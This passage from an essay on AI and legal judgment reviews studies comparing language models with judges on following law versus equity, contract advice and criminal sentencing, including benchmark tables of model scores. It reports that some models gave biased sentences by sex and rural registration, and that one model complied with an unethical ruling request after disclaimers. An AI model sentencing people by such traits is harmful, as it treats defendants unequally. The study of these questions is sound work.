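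Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the complete materials 25 times for each version. It reached the result the designers considered legally correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither the judges nor the model favoured the more likeable party to a statistically significant degree.

The judges' departures from the law were lopsided, as a count of who applied the cap shows.

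| Court | Correct result, on the designers' reading | Judges who applied the cap | GPT-5 runs that applied the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 1 of 8 | 0 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 9 of 25 | 0 of 50 |

The law called for the cap in 28 of the 61 cases (46 per cent), but the judges applied it in only 19 (31 per cent). In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) remarked that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap. Posner and Saran think that some of these judges were trying to do justice. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and a cap leaves the worst-injured victims without full compensation, whether or not they are likeable.

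If that is right, it should matter whether the law is a rule or a standard. A Wyoming judge who wants to avoid the cap after a crash in Kansas must break a plain rule, whereas a South Dakota judge, who applies a standard, can conclude that the state of the accident had the more significant relationship. Consistent with this, judges under the rule applied the cap 8 percentage points less often than the law required, while judges under the standard applied it 17 points less often.

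But only 13 judges worked under the rule, and the 8 points amount to one judge, since the law called for the cap five times and they applied it four times. Posner and Saran accept that they cannot establish an aversion to caps from these numbers. The bottom row of the table also fits their theory poorly, because nine South Dakota judges imposed the cap when the designers' reading would have spared Parker from it, which a judge who disliked caps had no reason to do.

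The old rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened may also explain both South Dakota rows. All 26 judges there who departed from the designers' reading applied that law. Klerman and Spamann say in a summary published by Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide by the old rule. Many of them had also misread the file or the law. Fourteen of the 26 wrote that the parties lived in different states, relying on where they lived after the accident, but the standard looks at where they lived when it happened. None of the 17 who avoided the cap in South Dakota mentioned the cap as a reason.

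The clearest attempts to do justice came from Wyoming, where both judges who avoided the cap invoked a "public policy exception" to the rule. This is how a judge would openly correct a rule instead of misapplying it. They are only two judges, but they gave a reason that an appeal court could examine.

Even their decisions would not easily pass Aristotle's test. A cap on damages takes effect only when injuries are serious enough to justify a large award, so Kansas legislators almost certainly foresaw badly injured plaintiffs. If they had been in court, they would probably have told the judge to apply the cap. Avoiding it is closer to disagreeing with the legislature than to correcting an oversight. Courts can act on such a disagreement openly by striking down the cap, if a constitution supports them. The Kansas Supreme Court did this in 2019, after the experiment, because the state's cap infringed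 the right to a jury trial. Posner and Saran count fourteen state supreme courts that have struck down similar caps.

### Results by model, and whether the standard had one answer

Posner and Saran ran the same test on seven other models.

| Model | Followed the law | Pattern in the departures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Followed the rule more than the standard |
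| GPT-4o | 90% | Followed the rule more than the standard; avoided the cap |
| o4-mini | 79% | Varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Followed the rule more than the standard; avoided the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always followed the standard, never the rule |

GPT-4.1 apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of which court was hearing the case, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Its score was close to the judges', but its errors all came from this one mistake, while the judges' decisions were scattered.

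GPT-4o's errors resemble the judges' much more closely. It went wrong 21 times, always in South Dakota and always by avoiding the cap. In twelve of those decisions it misread where the parties lived, as the judges had. In seven it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. GPT-5 neither misread where the parties lived nor avoided the cap. A model that misreads the parties' home state will also avoid the cap by accident, so these results don't show that GPT-4o had a sense of justice that GPT-5 lost.

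All these percentages depend on South Dakota's standard having a single correct answer, which Posner and Saran doubt. The Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, the source of the standard, tells courts to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment says that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship when the issue is damages. That wording allows exceptions, and the case file included a Hawaii decision that had gone the other way for a couple from New York.

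Posner and Saran quote one judge who recognisably applied the standard, choosing Kansas law because the car had been rented there, the accident had happened there and Parker had received all her treatment there. They present this as an example of good judgment, but the same judge also suggested that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison, which their appendix lists as a factual error.

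If South Dakota law permitted either answer, only the three departures in Wyoming were clearly against the law. The judges would then have stayed within the law in 58 of 61 cases, or 95 per cent, and the gap between them and GPT-5 would shrink from 48 percentage points to 5. In some of those 58 cases, the judge would still have reached a permissible result through a mistake about where people lived.

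GPT-5 got a perfect score in South Dakota by choosing the law of the parties' home state in all 100 runs. That uniformity could have come from a judge who had weighed the four considerations and reached a firm view, or from one who had turned "likely" into "always". To tell them apart, a tester would have to change facts that the standard makes relevant. Suppose that Parker and Rodgers had been strangers who happened to live in the same state, and had met in the state where the car crashed. A judge applying the standard would be less sure about using their home state's law, while one applying a hidden rule would be just as sure as before.

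### When the instructions say law, or justice

Posner and Saran mostly asked their models to decide a case without saying how. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, also varied whether they told the models to follow the law or do justice. They ran six experiments with short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared these with the decisions of lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

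People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when instructed to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by justice.

In the cook's case, a model of this kind would dismiss her claim under the first instruction and allow it under the second. The second result looks right, but the model might also allow a claim from a cook who had simply forgotten the deadline, if she needed the wages badly enough. Equity as Smith describes it requires attending to both considerations at once. Whoever wrote the model's instructions would have decided the cook's case in advance by choosing one word over another.

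A designer might try to restore the balance by splitting the task into two prompts, one for the legal result and one for whether anything about the case justifies departing from it. This would copy the two levels of law and equity, but it would need its own test, since a model that drops the rules whenever a prompt mentions justice might approve far too many exceptions.

In the same study, asking for reasons or showing precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. This seems to conflict with the war crimes experiment, where the precedent influenced GPT-4o but not the judges. The results may be compatible, because the precedent in the war crimes file settled what the law was, whereas a precedent that only confirms a rule the model already follows would not change its decision. Prompting was slightly more successful for Katz and Zamir than for Posner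 and Saran. When Katz and Zamir asked models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, the models became somewhat less formalist but stayed far more rigid than people.

The models' decisions varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir call this generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks. A claimant would be glad that her result does not depend on which judge she gets. But when judges disagree, an appeal court sees both answers and can choose between them. If every court used a model that dismissed late claims after floods, no court would rule the other way.

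Katz has also studied whether people who hold contractual rights show the restraint that Aristotle praised. In experiments summarised in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up a right, or even shared a loss, when the other party to a contract faced genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. Katz calls the difference an "empathy gap".

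Such a gap would matter before any dispute reached a judge. If the restaurant asked GPT-4o whether to insist on the thirty-day deadline, it might well learn only that it was entitled to. But people's leniency also has limits. Katz and Feldman, in *The Promise and Perils of Empathy in Contracts*, found that willingness to overlook a breach depends on whether the breaching party is a person or a company, and on whether the parties negotiated the contract formally. They also point out that empathy can transfer wealth from empathetic people to people who lack it. A firm that never waives its rights would therefore benefit if its customers sometimes waived theirs.

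### Why the models follow the law

Posner and Saran's main explanation is that language models learn from what judges write. Judges present their decisions as the result of applying the law, and most textbooks and civics lessons describe them the same way, an account Posner and Saran call the "official story". None of the judges who spared Horvat wrote that they sympathized with him, so a model trained on their opinions would learn that a defendant's character is irrelevant. Training on more opinions of this kind would not help, because they all leave out the reason for the departure.

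This explanation fits how GPT-4o behaved as a realist, when it used moral and policy arguments only to defend the rule, and how it responded when asked directly to consider sympathy. But it does not explain why older and weaker models departed from the law more often than newer ones, since all of them had presumably read the official story. The newer models may simply be better at working out what the law requires. In the car accident case, that meant keeping track of two states, two dates and a later move, and the judges who failed at this also departed from the law.

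The companies that train the models may also be responsible for the models' formalism. Posner and Saran suspect that developers built in a safeguard that favours the rule of law. When they asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it produced a lecture before complying, and then surrounded its opinion with disclaimers. If there is such a safeguard, developers could presumably change it. Posner and Saran tested only general-purpose models with ordinary prompts, and they accept that further training on particular kinds of decision might produce a less formalist judge.

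One experiment suggests that an AI system's advice on whether to break a contract depends heavily on its developer. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a better offer when the other side would be fully compensated. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 per cent of the time. All of them had correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic errors do not explain the disagreement.

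The instructions also affected the models' advice, but not in a consistent direction. When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time with or without that instruction.

Models that agree on a clear legal rule may diverge widely when the law leaves the choice open, as it does in questions of equitable discretion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave identical answers throughout the car accident experiment, but that experiment tested whether they followed what its designers considered settled law. In Rizner's experiment, the law allowed either course, at a price, and the results depended on which company's model gave the advice.

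The newest systems in Posner and Saran's two experiments are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and those in Katz and Zamir's are older. Developers have since released several generations of models, including the GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash that Demir tested for abstention. Posner and Saran think models are clearly moving towards perfect formalism. The results for the top two models in their table support this view, but the trend could reverse with a change in training, and it is weak evidence of what a newer model would do if its instructions mentioned both law and justice.

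### Better judges or worse ones

On a formalist view, the models judged better. They ignored facts that the law treats as irrelevant, did not confuse the two states, and gave coherent reasons. Posner and Saran consider a comparison with bail in New York, where judges may detain a defendant only to prevent flight. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical program predicted flight much better than the judges, and that using it could reduce jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. This was partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the statute excluded both.

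A realist can interpret the same events in the judges' favour. The statute had a single criterion, and judges found a way to avoid releasing dangerous people when it required them to. Posner and Saran argue that such adjustments prevent absurd results and help keep public confidence. On this view, a court that applied every statute exactly as written would soon reach an indefensible decision.

Posner and Saran lean towards the realist side because GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did, and few people would want students to replace judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

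The argument depends on experienced judges being better than students at what the experiment measured. People have other reasons to prefer experienced judges, who have learned to run a trial, assess witnesses and foresee how a ruling will work in practice. A judge could be better than a student at all of that and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. The judges' results in the war crimes case do not look much like wisdom either, since the judges were more willing to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent favored him.

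Sympathy is also different from equity. Horvat's remorse did not reveal a case that the law on aiding war crimes had failed to foresee, and he and Vuković had done the same things during the war. A court can consider remorse when it sets the length of a sentence, but if it acquits only one of them because he behaved better afterwards, it treats like cases differently. GPT-4o ignored the difference between the two men, as an equitable judge should have, but it may have done so only because it ignored everything of that kind.

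The judges' silence makes the realist defence harder to accept. If a judge departs from the law for a good reason but writes down a different one, the parties cannot answer the real reason and later courts cannot follow it. The Chancellors acted openly when they stopped a creditor from relying on his legal rights. Judges could correct an unjust result openly too, as the two in Wyoming tried to, and an automated judge could be required to do the same. Posner and Saran notice that a model that copied real judges perfectly would have to decide like a realist and write like a formalist, and they doubt that any democracy would accept a machine designed to conceal its reasons.

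A better test of equity would separately vary whether the rule's purpose applies to the case and how likable the claimant is. For example, four cooks might each file on day thirty-one. Two are pleasant and two are rude, and in each pair one was late because of the flood and the other because she overslept. A strict formalist would dismiss all four claims, a judge moved by sympathy would allow those of the two pleasant cooks, and an equitable judge would allow those of the two delayed by the flood. In Posner and Saran's experiments, a model that ignores sympathy gets the same score whether or not it would have made an exception for the flood.

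## Proportionate sentences: fitting the punishment to the case

Remorse such as Horvat's can properly affect a sentence, and the law gives judges discretion most openly in sentencing. A statute may leave the judge to choose anything from probation to ten years in prison for the same offence. The main principle for choosing is proportionality, which requires a punishment to fit the seriousness of the offence and how much the offender is to blame.

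### Ranking crimes and anchoring the scale

In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch explains proportionality by comparing a fine with a tax. Both take money, but only the fine expresses disapproval. A heavier punishment expresses more disapproval, so a court that punishes two equally blameworthy people differently treats one as worse than the other. Von Hirsch thinks this is unfair even when it prevents crime.

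He measures the seriousness of a crime by the harm it did or risked and by the offender's culpability, for instance whether she acted on purpose or carelessly. To compare crimes as different as burglary and assault, he would consider how much each typically lowers a victim's quality of life. Out of sympathy for human weakness, he would also give first offenders a modest discount that would shrink with each new offense.

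Proportionality has two parts, ordinal and cardinal. Ordinal proportionality requires that people who commit similar crimes receive similar punishments, and that worse crimes receive heavier ones. *Commensurability and Crime Prevention*, a study of sentencing systems, adds that the gaps between penalties should reflect the gaps in seriousness between crimes. Cardinal proportionality requires that a punishment be reasonable for the crime in absolute terms.

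A legal system can rank crimes perfectly and still impose absurd sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* illustrates. One country might punish every crime with a fine between $1 and $100, and another with 40 to 60 years in prison. Both could rank crimes correctly, but the first would fine a murderer $100 and the second would imprison a litterer for 40 years. A legal system therefore has to fix the punishments for a few crimes, and can then place the others between them.

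Von Hirsch doubts that anyone could work out by reflection whether an armed robber deserves two years or three. He regards the anchors as partly conventional but wants them low, because a very harsh system relies more on threats than on moral appeal. Once a country has chosen its anchors, however, it is unjust to give one robber two years and an equally culpable one three.

A program could learn a country's anchors from past sentences, but it could not deduce them. A language model trained on text from many countries might rank crimes sensibly and still give a burglar in Norway a sentence typical of American courts. Ranking may be easier to automate. The Encyclopedia cites evidence that people from very different backgrounds rank core wrongs such as violence, theft and fraud in much the same order. They agree even about the effect of small variations, such as whether a thief entered an open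 garage or broke into a locked house. Combining harm and culpability into one measure is harder. Hart asked whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding one policeman.

Philosophers also disagree about the principle of proportionality itself. Berman (2020) calls their consensus on it superficial, because they differ on whether a sentence can be disproportionately lenient and whether proportionality supports absolute judgments. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, argues that some problems with von Hirsch's account cannot be solved. Anyone designing a program to give proportionate sentences would first have to choose a version of the principle.

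### Two thefts of $40,000

Suppose a guideline sets a sentence of 12 to 18 months for an employee who steals between $30,000 and $50,000. Nadia and Paul, bookkeepers at two branches of a restaurant chain, each steal $40,000. Nadia spends the money on her son's operation, confesses before anyone notices, and repays half. Paul spends his on sports betting and lets a colleague take the blame for two months.

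Equal treatment seems to require the same sentence for both, since they committed the same crime and took the same amount, while individual treatment seems to require different sentences. The two demands are compatible in theory, because ordinal proportionality requires equal punishment only for equal blame, and Paul is more to blame. The guideline's drafters could write this difference into the guideline by subtracting four months for an early confession and adding six for letting someone else take the blame.

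The conflict appears when a case depends on something the drafters did not list. Nadia's judge gives her six months because of the operation. A third bookkeeper, Rosa, stole the same amount for the same reason, but her judge thinks medical bills are no excuse and gives her fifteen months. Each judge considered the individual carefully and could defend the sentence, yet two equally blameworthy women received very different punishments. Making the range binding would bring Nadia's and Rosa's sentences closer together, but it would also bring Nadia's closer to Paul's.

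Judges may also consider facts that have little to do with blame. If Paul were raising a daughter alone, he would be no less guilty, but a judge might show him mercy for her sake. If he were addicted to gambling, some judges would blame him less, while others would worry about him stealing again.

### The American guidelines before and after Booker

The United States has tried to encode sentencing on a large scale. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984, and the Commission published its first guidelines in 1987 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Sentencing Process*, 2026). Before then, sentences depended heavily on the judge. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable cases differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. The difference shrank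 under the guidelines.

The U.S. federal sentencing guidelines turn the facts of the offence and the offender's criminal record into a range of months, and judges originally had to sentence within it. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Booker* (2005) shows how this worked. A jury convicted Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, after hearing that he had 92.5 grams in his duffel bag. That amount and his record gave a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years, about eight more than the original range allowed.

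Judges could depart from the range if a case involved a circumstance "not adequately taken into consideration by the Sentencing Commission". Like Aristotle's test, this let judges correct the drafters' oversights. But the Supreme Court pointed out that departures were unavailable in most cases, because the Commission would already have considered everything relevant. The more thorough the Commission was, the less judges could do about a sentence that seemed unjust. If the Commission had considered sick children and decided that they should rarely matter, Nadia's judge would have had no oversight to correct.

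While the guidelines were still binding, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that statistical models could account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in sentences, up from 30 to 40 per cent before the guidelines. In that sense, the guidelines made sentencing much easier for a program to imitate. But predictable sentences are not necessarily proportionate. Sentences based only on drug weight would be perfectly predictable, even though they ignored everything else about the case. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy* repeats an old criticism that the guidelines rely too heavily on easily counted things such as drug quantity and financial loss. Programmers face the same temptation, because the $40,000 in Nadia's case is already a number, unlike her reasons.

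The Supreme Court held in 2005 that Booker's sentence violated his right to a jury trial, because it depended on facts that only the judge had found. To fix this, the Court struck down the provision that made the guidelines binding. Judges must still consult the range, but they may choose a different sentence in light of the offender's history, the seriousness of the crime and other factors listed in the statute. Appeal courts then review whether the sentence is reasonable. The Court thought this best served Congress's aims of avoiding unwarranted disparities and leaving room for individual sentences.

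Judges have used their new freedom. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 51.5 per cent of sentences in the 2025 fiscal year were within the guideline range, while 31.2 per cent were "variances", meaning that the judge went outside the range because of the wider statutory factors. The old departures became so rare that the Commission abolished them from 1 November 2025, as it explains in its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). Judges now first calculate the range and then decide on a sentence after considering all the statutory factors, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The second step requires discretion, but software could easily do the arithmetic in the first, although someone would still have to decide whether Booker had the extra 566 grams.

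Researchers disagree about whether this freedom has made sentences less equal. Criminal Legal News' *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent Longer* reports on a study of more than 140,000 cases in 30 cities, which found that differences between judges grew in 25 of them after *Booker*. In Philadelphia, some judges gave sentences 63 per cent longer than their colleagues did for the same crimes. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission, however, quotes a study that found no evidence that overall disparity had increased, and found a small reduction immediately after the ruling.

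An encoded scale also needs maintenance. In April 2026 the Sentencing Commission voted to remove more than two dozen offence characteristics that courts rarely or never applied, and to adjust the economic crime guidelines for inflation for the first time in over a decade, according to Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). As prices rise, a theft of $40,000 does less harm, but it leads to the same sentencing range unless someone changes the thresholds. Inflation had therefore been making the guidelines harsher without anyone deciding they should be. A model trained on sentences from those years would learn the harsher scale.

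### Why a risk score cannot measure desert

Courts already use software at sentencing, mostly to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The best-known dispute over this use is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate him on three risk scales, and he scored high on all three. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

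Loomis argued that the judge had sentenced him on the basis of group data. COMPAS compares an offender with a group of similar people and does not calculate how likely a specific person is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. Judges may consider them alongside other factors, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The court called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentences also have purposes unrelated to predicting crime, such as retribution.

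The same fact can make an offender more likely to commit another crime and less deserving of punishment for the one he committed. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. Yet many courts consider youth a reason to blame someone less. Even a perfectly accurate risk score would show only whether Nadia or Paul will steal again, not which of them deserves more punishment for the $40,000 already stolen.

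Real risk scores are far from perfect. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review studies that measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a tool will assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In larger studies of the tools used at sentencing, AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. They also note that a judge may see signs of remorse that the software has no record of. They conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

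Some theorists propose a compromise in which desert sets the upper and lower limits of a sentence and risk determines where it falls between them. If Paul deserved between 12 and 18 months, his gambling addiction could justify giving him the full 18. Von Hirsch rejects this because someone who did the same thing but was less likely to repeat it would get 12 months and therefore less blame.

The Wisconsin court's limits are also difficult to apply. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, but judges may use low scores to divert offenders who would otherwise go. Paul could therefore go to prison partly because he lacks the low score that kept Nadia out. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes a critic, Slobogin, who doubts that judges can prevent a high score from affecting the sentence. Loomis's trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence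 without COMPAS, but nobody, perhaps including the judge, can check this.

### Three judgments for every case

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could choose the sentence itself. They collected 256 completed criminal cases with public recordings or footage, from 18 countries and across 18 types of charge. They gave each model the audio, images from the video, written evidence, background on the case, and the relevant statutes and precedents, but changed the participants' names and withheld the real outcome. The model had to decide the charge, the type of outcome and the length of the sentence, and give its reasons.

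Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gives the court's actual decision. A second, the rigid judgment, applies the statute to the facts without regard to the circumstances. A third, the ungrounded judgment, responds to the story but relies on reasons that the law does not support. In Nadia's case, the court's judgment might be eight months in prison and the rigid one fifteen months. The ungrounded one might acquit her on the ground that a mother may steal for her child, a defence that no statute provides.

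Tu and colleagues then determined which of the three judgments was closest to the model's, using this distance:

ρ = λ₁ × [1 if the types of outcome differ, otherwise 0] + λ₂ × |log(1 + s) − log(1 + s′)| / log(1 + m)

Here s and s′ are the lengths of the two sentences, m is the longest sentence in the data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Because of the logarithms, the same difference counts for more when sentences are short. If the lengths are in months, the difference between 12 and 24 counts about seven times as much as that between 120 and 132. For Nadia, a prison sentence of ten months would be closest to the court's judgment, and one of twelve months to the rigid one.

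A model misses when its judgment is closer to the rigid or the ungrounded one than to the court's. The polarity score shows which kind of miss is more common:

polarity = (rigid misses − ungrounded misses) / all misses

Polarity ranges from −1, when every miss is ungrounded, to 1, when every miss is rigid. GPT-5.6 missed 8 of Tu and colleagues' 128 evaluation cases. Seven misses were rigid and one was ungrounded, so its polarity was (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of cases. JusticeAgent, in the last row, is software that Tu and colleagues built around one of the models.

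| System | Closest to the court | Rigid misses | Ungrounded misses | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with JusticeAgent | 109 | 12 | 7 | 0.26 |

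The first four models are commercial, and their misses were mostly rigid, which fits the formalism Posner and Saran found in an appeal. The next three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their misses were mostly ungrounded.

The commercial models made fewer rigid errors than most of the open-weight models, even though their polarity scores make them look more rigid. Gemma made 26 rigid errors and GPT-5.6 made 7. GPT-5.6 has the higher polarity because it made almost no ungrounded errors, so its errors were mainly rigid. Polarity describes the mix of a model's errors and should be read together with their number.

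Tu and colleagues say that the direction of the errors changes with scale. The evidence is weak, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is roughly ten times the size of the other two open-weight models and has nearly the same polarity. The difference may instead come from how companies train their commercial models.

### What the agent framework changed

JusticeAgent divides the work among several copies of the same model. A coordinating agent first lists the elements of the offence, which are the facts the law requires for a conviction, and maps how they depend on each other. The seriousness of an assault, for example, depends on the injury. Separate agents then examine the evidence for each element and either report a finding with its sources or mark the element as unproven. Once every element is resolved, a judge agent decides the case. It may rely only on facts the other agents have established, and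 must support each element of the charge.

The judge agent also receives "contextual skills", short lessons about how courts in the same country have treated similar circumstances for the same type of offence. JusticeAgent extracts these lessons from its own earlier work on a separate set of cases. A checking program evaluates each use of a lesson without seeing whether the final judgment was right, so that a lesson isn't credited for a judgment that was right by luck. The system keeps a lesson only once there is enough evidence that it is reliable.

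With this framework, Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the court in 109 cases instead of 70, without any change to the model. Ungrounded misses fell from 39 to 7 and rigid ones from 19 to 12. Tu and colleagues also tried six rival frameworks on the same model. These reduced ungrounded misses to between 2 and 18 but left 17 to 23 rigid ones, about as many as the model made alone. Better access to statutes and evidence apparently reduces a model's ungrounded reasoning, but does much less to help it identify cases where circumstances call for a different result.

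JusticeAgent did better on rigid errors, but its contextual skills helped only a little with both rigid and ungrounded errors. Removing them added two misses of each kind, and polarity fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22. These figures hardly support Tu and colleagues' claim that misses drift towards the rigid judgment without the skills. Removing the map of elements had a clearer effect, raising ungrounded misses from 7 to 17.

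Even if the skills work as intended, they record what courts have usually done, so they are weak in new circumstances, as statistical prediction is.

### What agreement with a court proves

The recorded sentence is not necessarily the just one. If Nadia had come before one of the harshest judges in Philadelphia, a model that gave her the sentence typical of that judge's colleagues could be marked wrong without good grounds. As in the European human rights cases, it matters which judgment the developers treat as correct, and several sentences may be equally defensible. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025), a study of Chinese injury cases, allows for this by accepting any prediction within 20 per cent or two months of the real sentence, whichever is larger. For a five-year sentence, any prediction from four to six years would count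 as correct.

The sample is also small. If one of GPT-5.6's seven rigid misses had been ungrounded instead, its polarity would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.50. Gemini's score of 0.17 has a margin of error of 0.49, so the test does not show whether Gemini tends toward rigid or ungrounded misses. JusticeAgent's lead over the rival frameworks is also within the margin of error.

The distance measure compares only outcomes. A model that gave Nadia nine months because it misread $40,000 as $14,000 would count as agreeing with the court. A model whose sentence was closest to the ungrounded judgment might have argued carefully from the statute but got a fact wrong. When Tu and colleagues describe the open-weight models as arguing from unsupported grounds, they infer the argument from the outcome.

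GPT-5.6 gave exactly the recorded sentence in 85 per cent of the cases, which is almost too good, given that human judges often disagree about sentences. In some cases the law may have left the court little choice. As with *Riggs*, the model's training data may also have included accounts of some of the cases, because those with public footage tend to attract news coverage, and changing people's names does not disguise the events. Tu and colleagues blocked internet searches during the test, but that would not remove what a model had already learned.

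### Other comparisons with human sentences

Other recent studies found much less agreement. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why sentences are harder to predict than charges. In one example, a court gave a man named Deng three years for obtaining 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. The provincial rules classify this as a "huge" amount, which calls for more than three years in prison. The statute does not specify the threshold, so a model must find it elsewhere and then decide how much to reduce the sentence because Deng confessed, compensated the victim and was forgiven.

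The researchers divided sentences into ten bands, such as six to nine months. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, chose the right band in about 38 per cent of cases. A much older kind of program, which relies on how often words appear and was trained on past judgments, was right 42 per cent of the time on the larger of the two sets of cases. That program has no concept of forgiveness, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a system can weigh circumstances.

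In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ignore circumstances that should not affect a sentence. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, producing 177,100 versions. They excluded cases where the changed fact could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They asked 16 models to sentence the defendants.

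On average, the models changed their decision in more than 15 per cent of cases when such a fact changed, even at the setting that minimises randomness. Some of these changes were probably noise, but many followed a pattern. Of the 15 models tested at that setting, 14 showed significant bias overall. Where sex or household registration made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Many models' sentences also varied with the level of the court, perhaps because higher courts usually hear more serious cases.

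The models' sentences were also far from the actual ones. The average error was more than five years, or 219 per cent of the actual sentence. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100 per cent, so an average this high means the models sometimes gave sentences several times too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step. Newer ones may do better, but in the study neither larger nor more recent models were less biased.

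Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were more biased. Hu and colleagues think this is because models learn the inequalities in the judgments. Earlier research found that Chinese courts punish rural defendants more severely, so a model that does the same will come closer to the recorded sentences than one that treats those defendants fairly.

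## Deciding whether to report wrongdoing or danger

A judge may come across wrongdoing or danger that nobody has asked her to rule on, and she then has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose the employer in the cook's case files his messages to the manager to prove which hours the cook worked. In one, he tells the manager to disconnect the kitchen's gas alarm because it keeps going off during dinner. In another, he gives two different totals for the same evening's takings, which could mean that the restaurant hides income from the tax office. Neither message affects the wage claim.

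Her answer depends on how strong the evidence is, how grave the harm would be, and how much confidentiality is worth. The employer may have replaced the alarm the next day, and the two totals may be the takings with and without tips. An explosion could kill a roomful of diners, while unpaid tax costs the state money. The employer handed over the messages for a lawsuit, and litigants will hide more documents if courts search them for other offences. In an ordinary dispute, a judge hears both sides before deciding, but here she would have to decide from the papers alone, and she could not take a report back.

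### Duties and permissions

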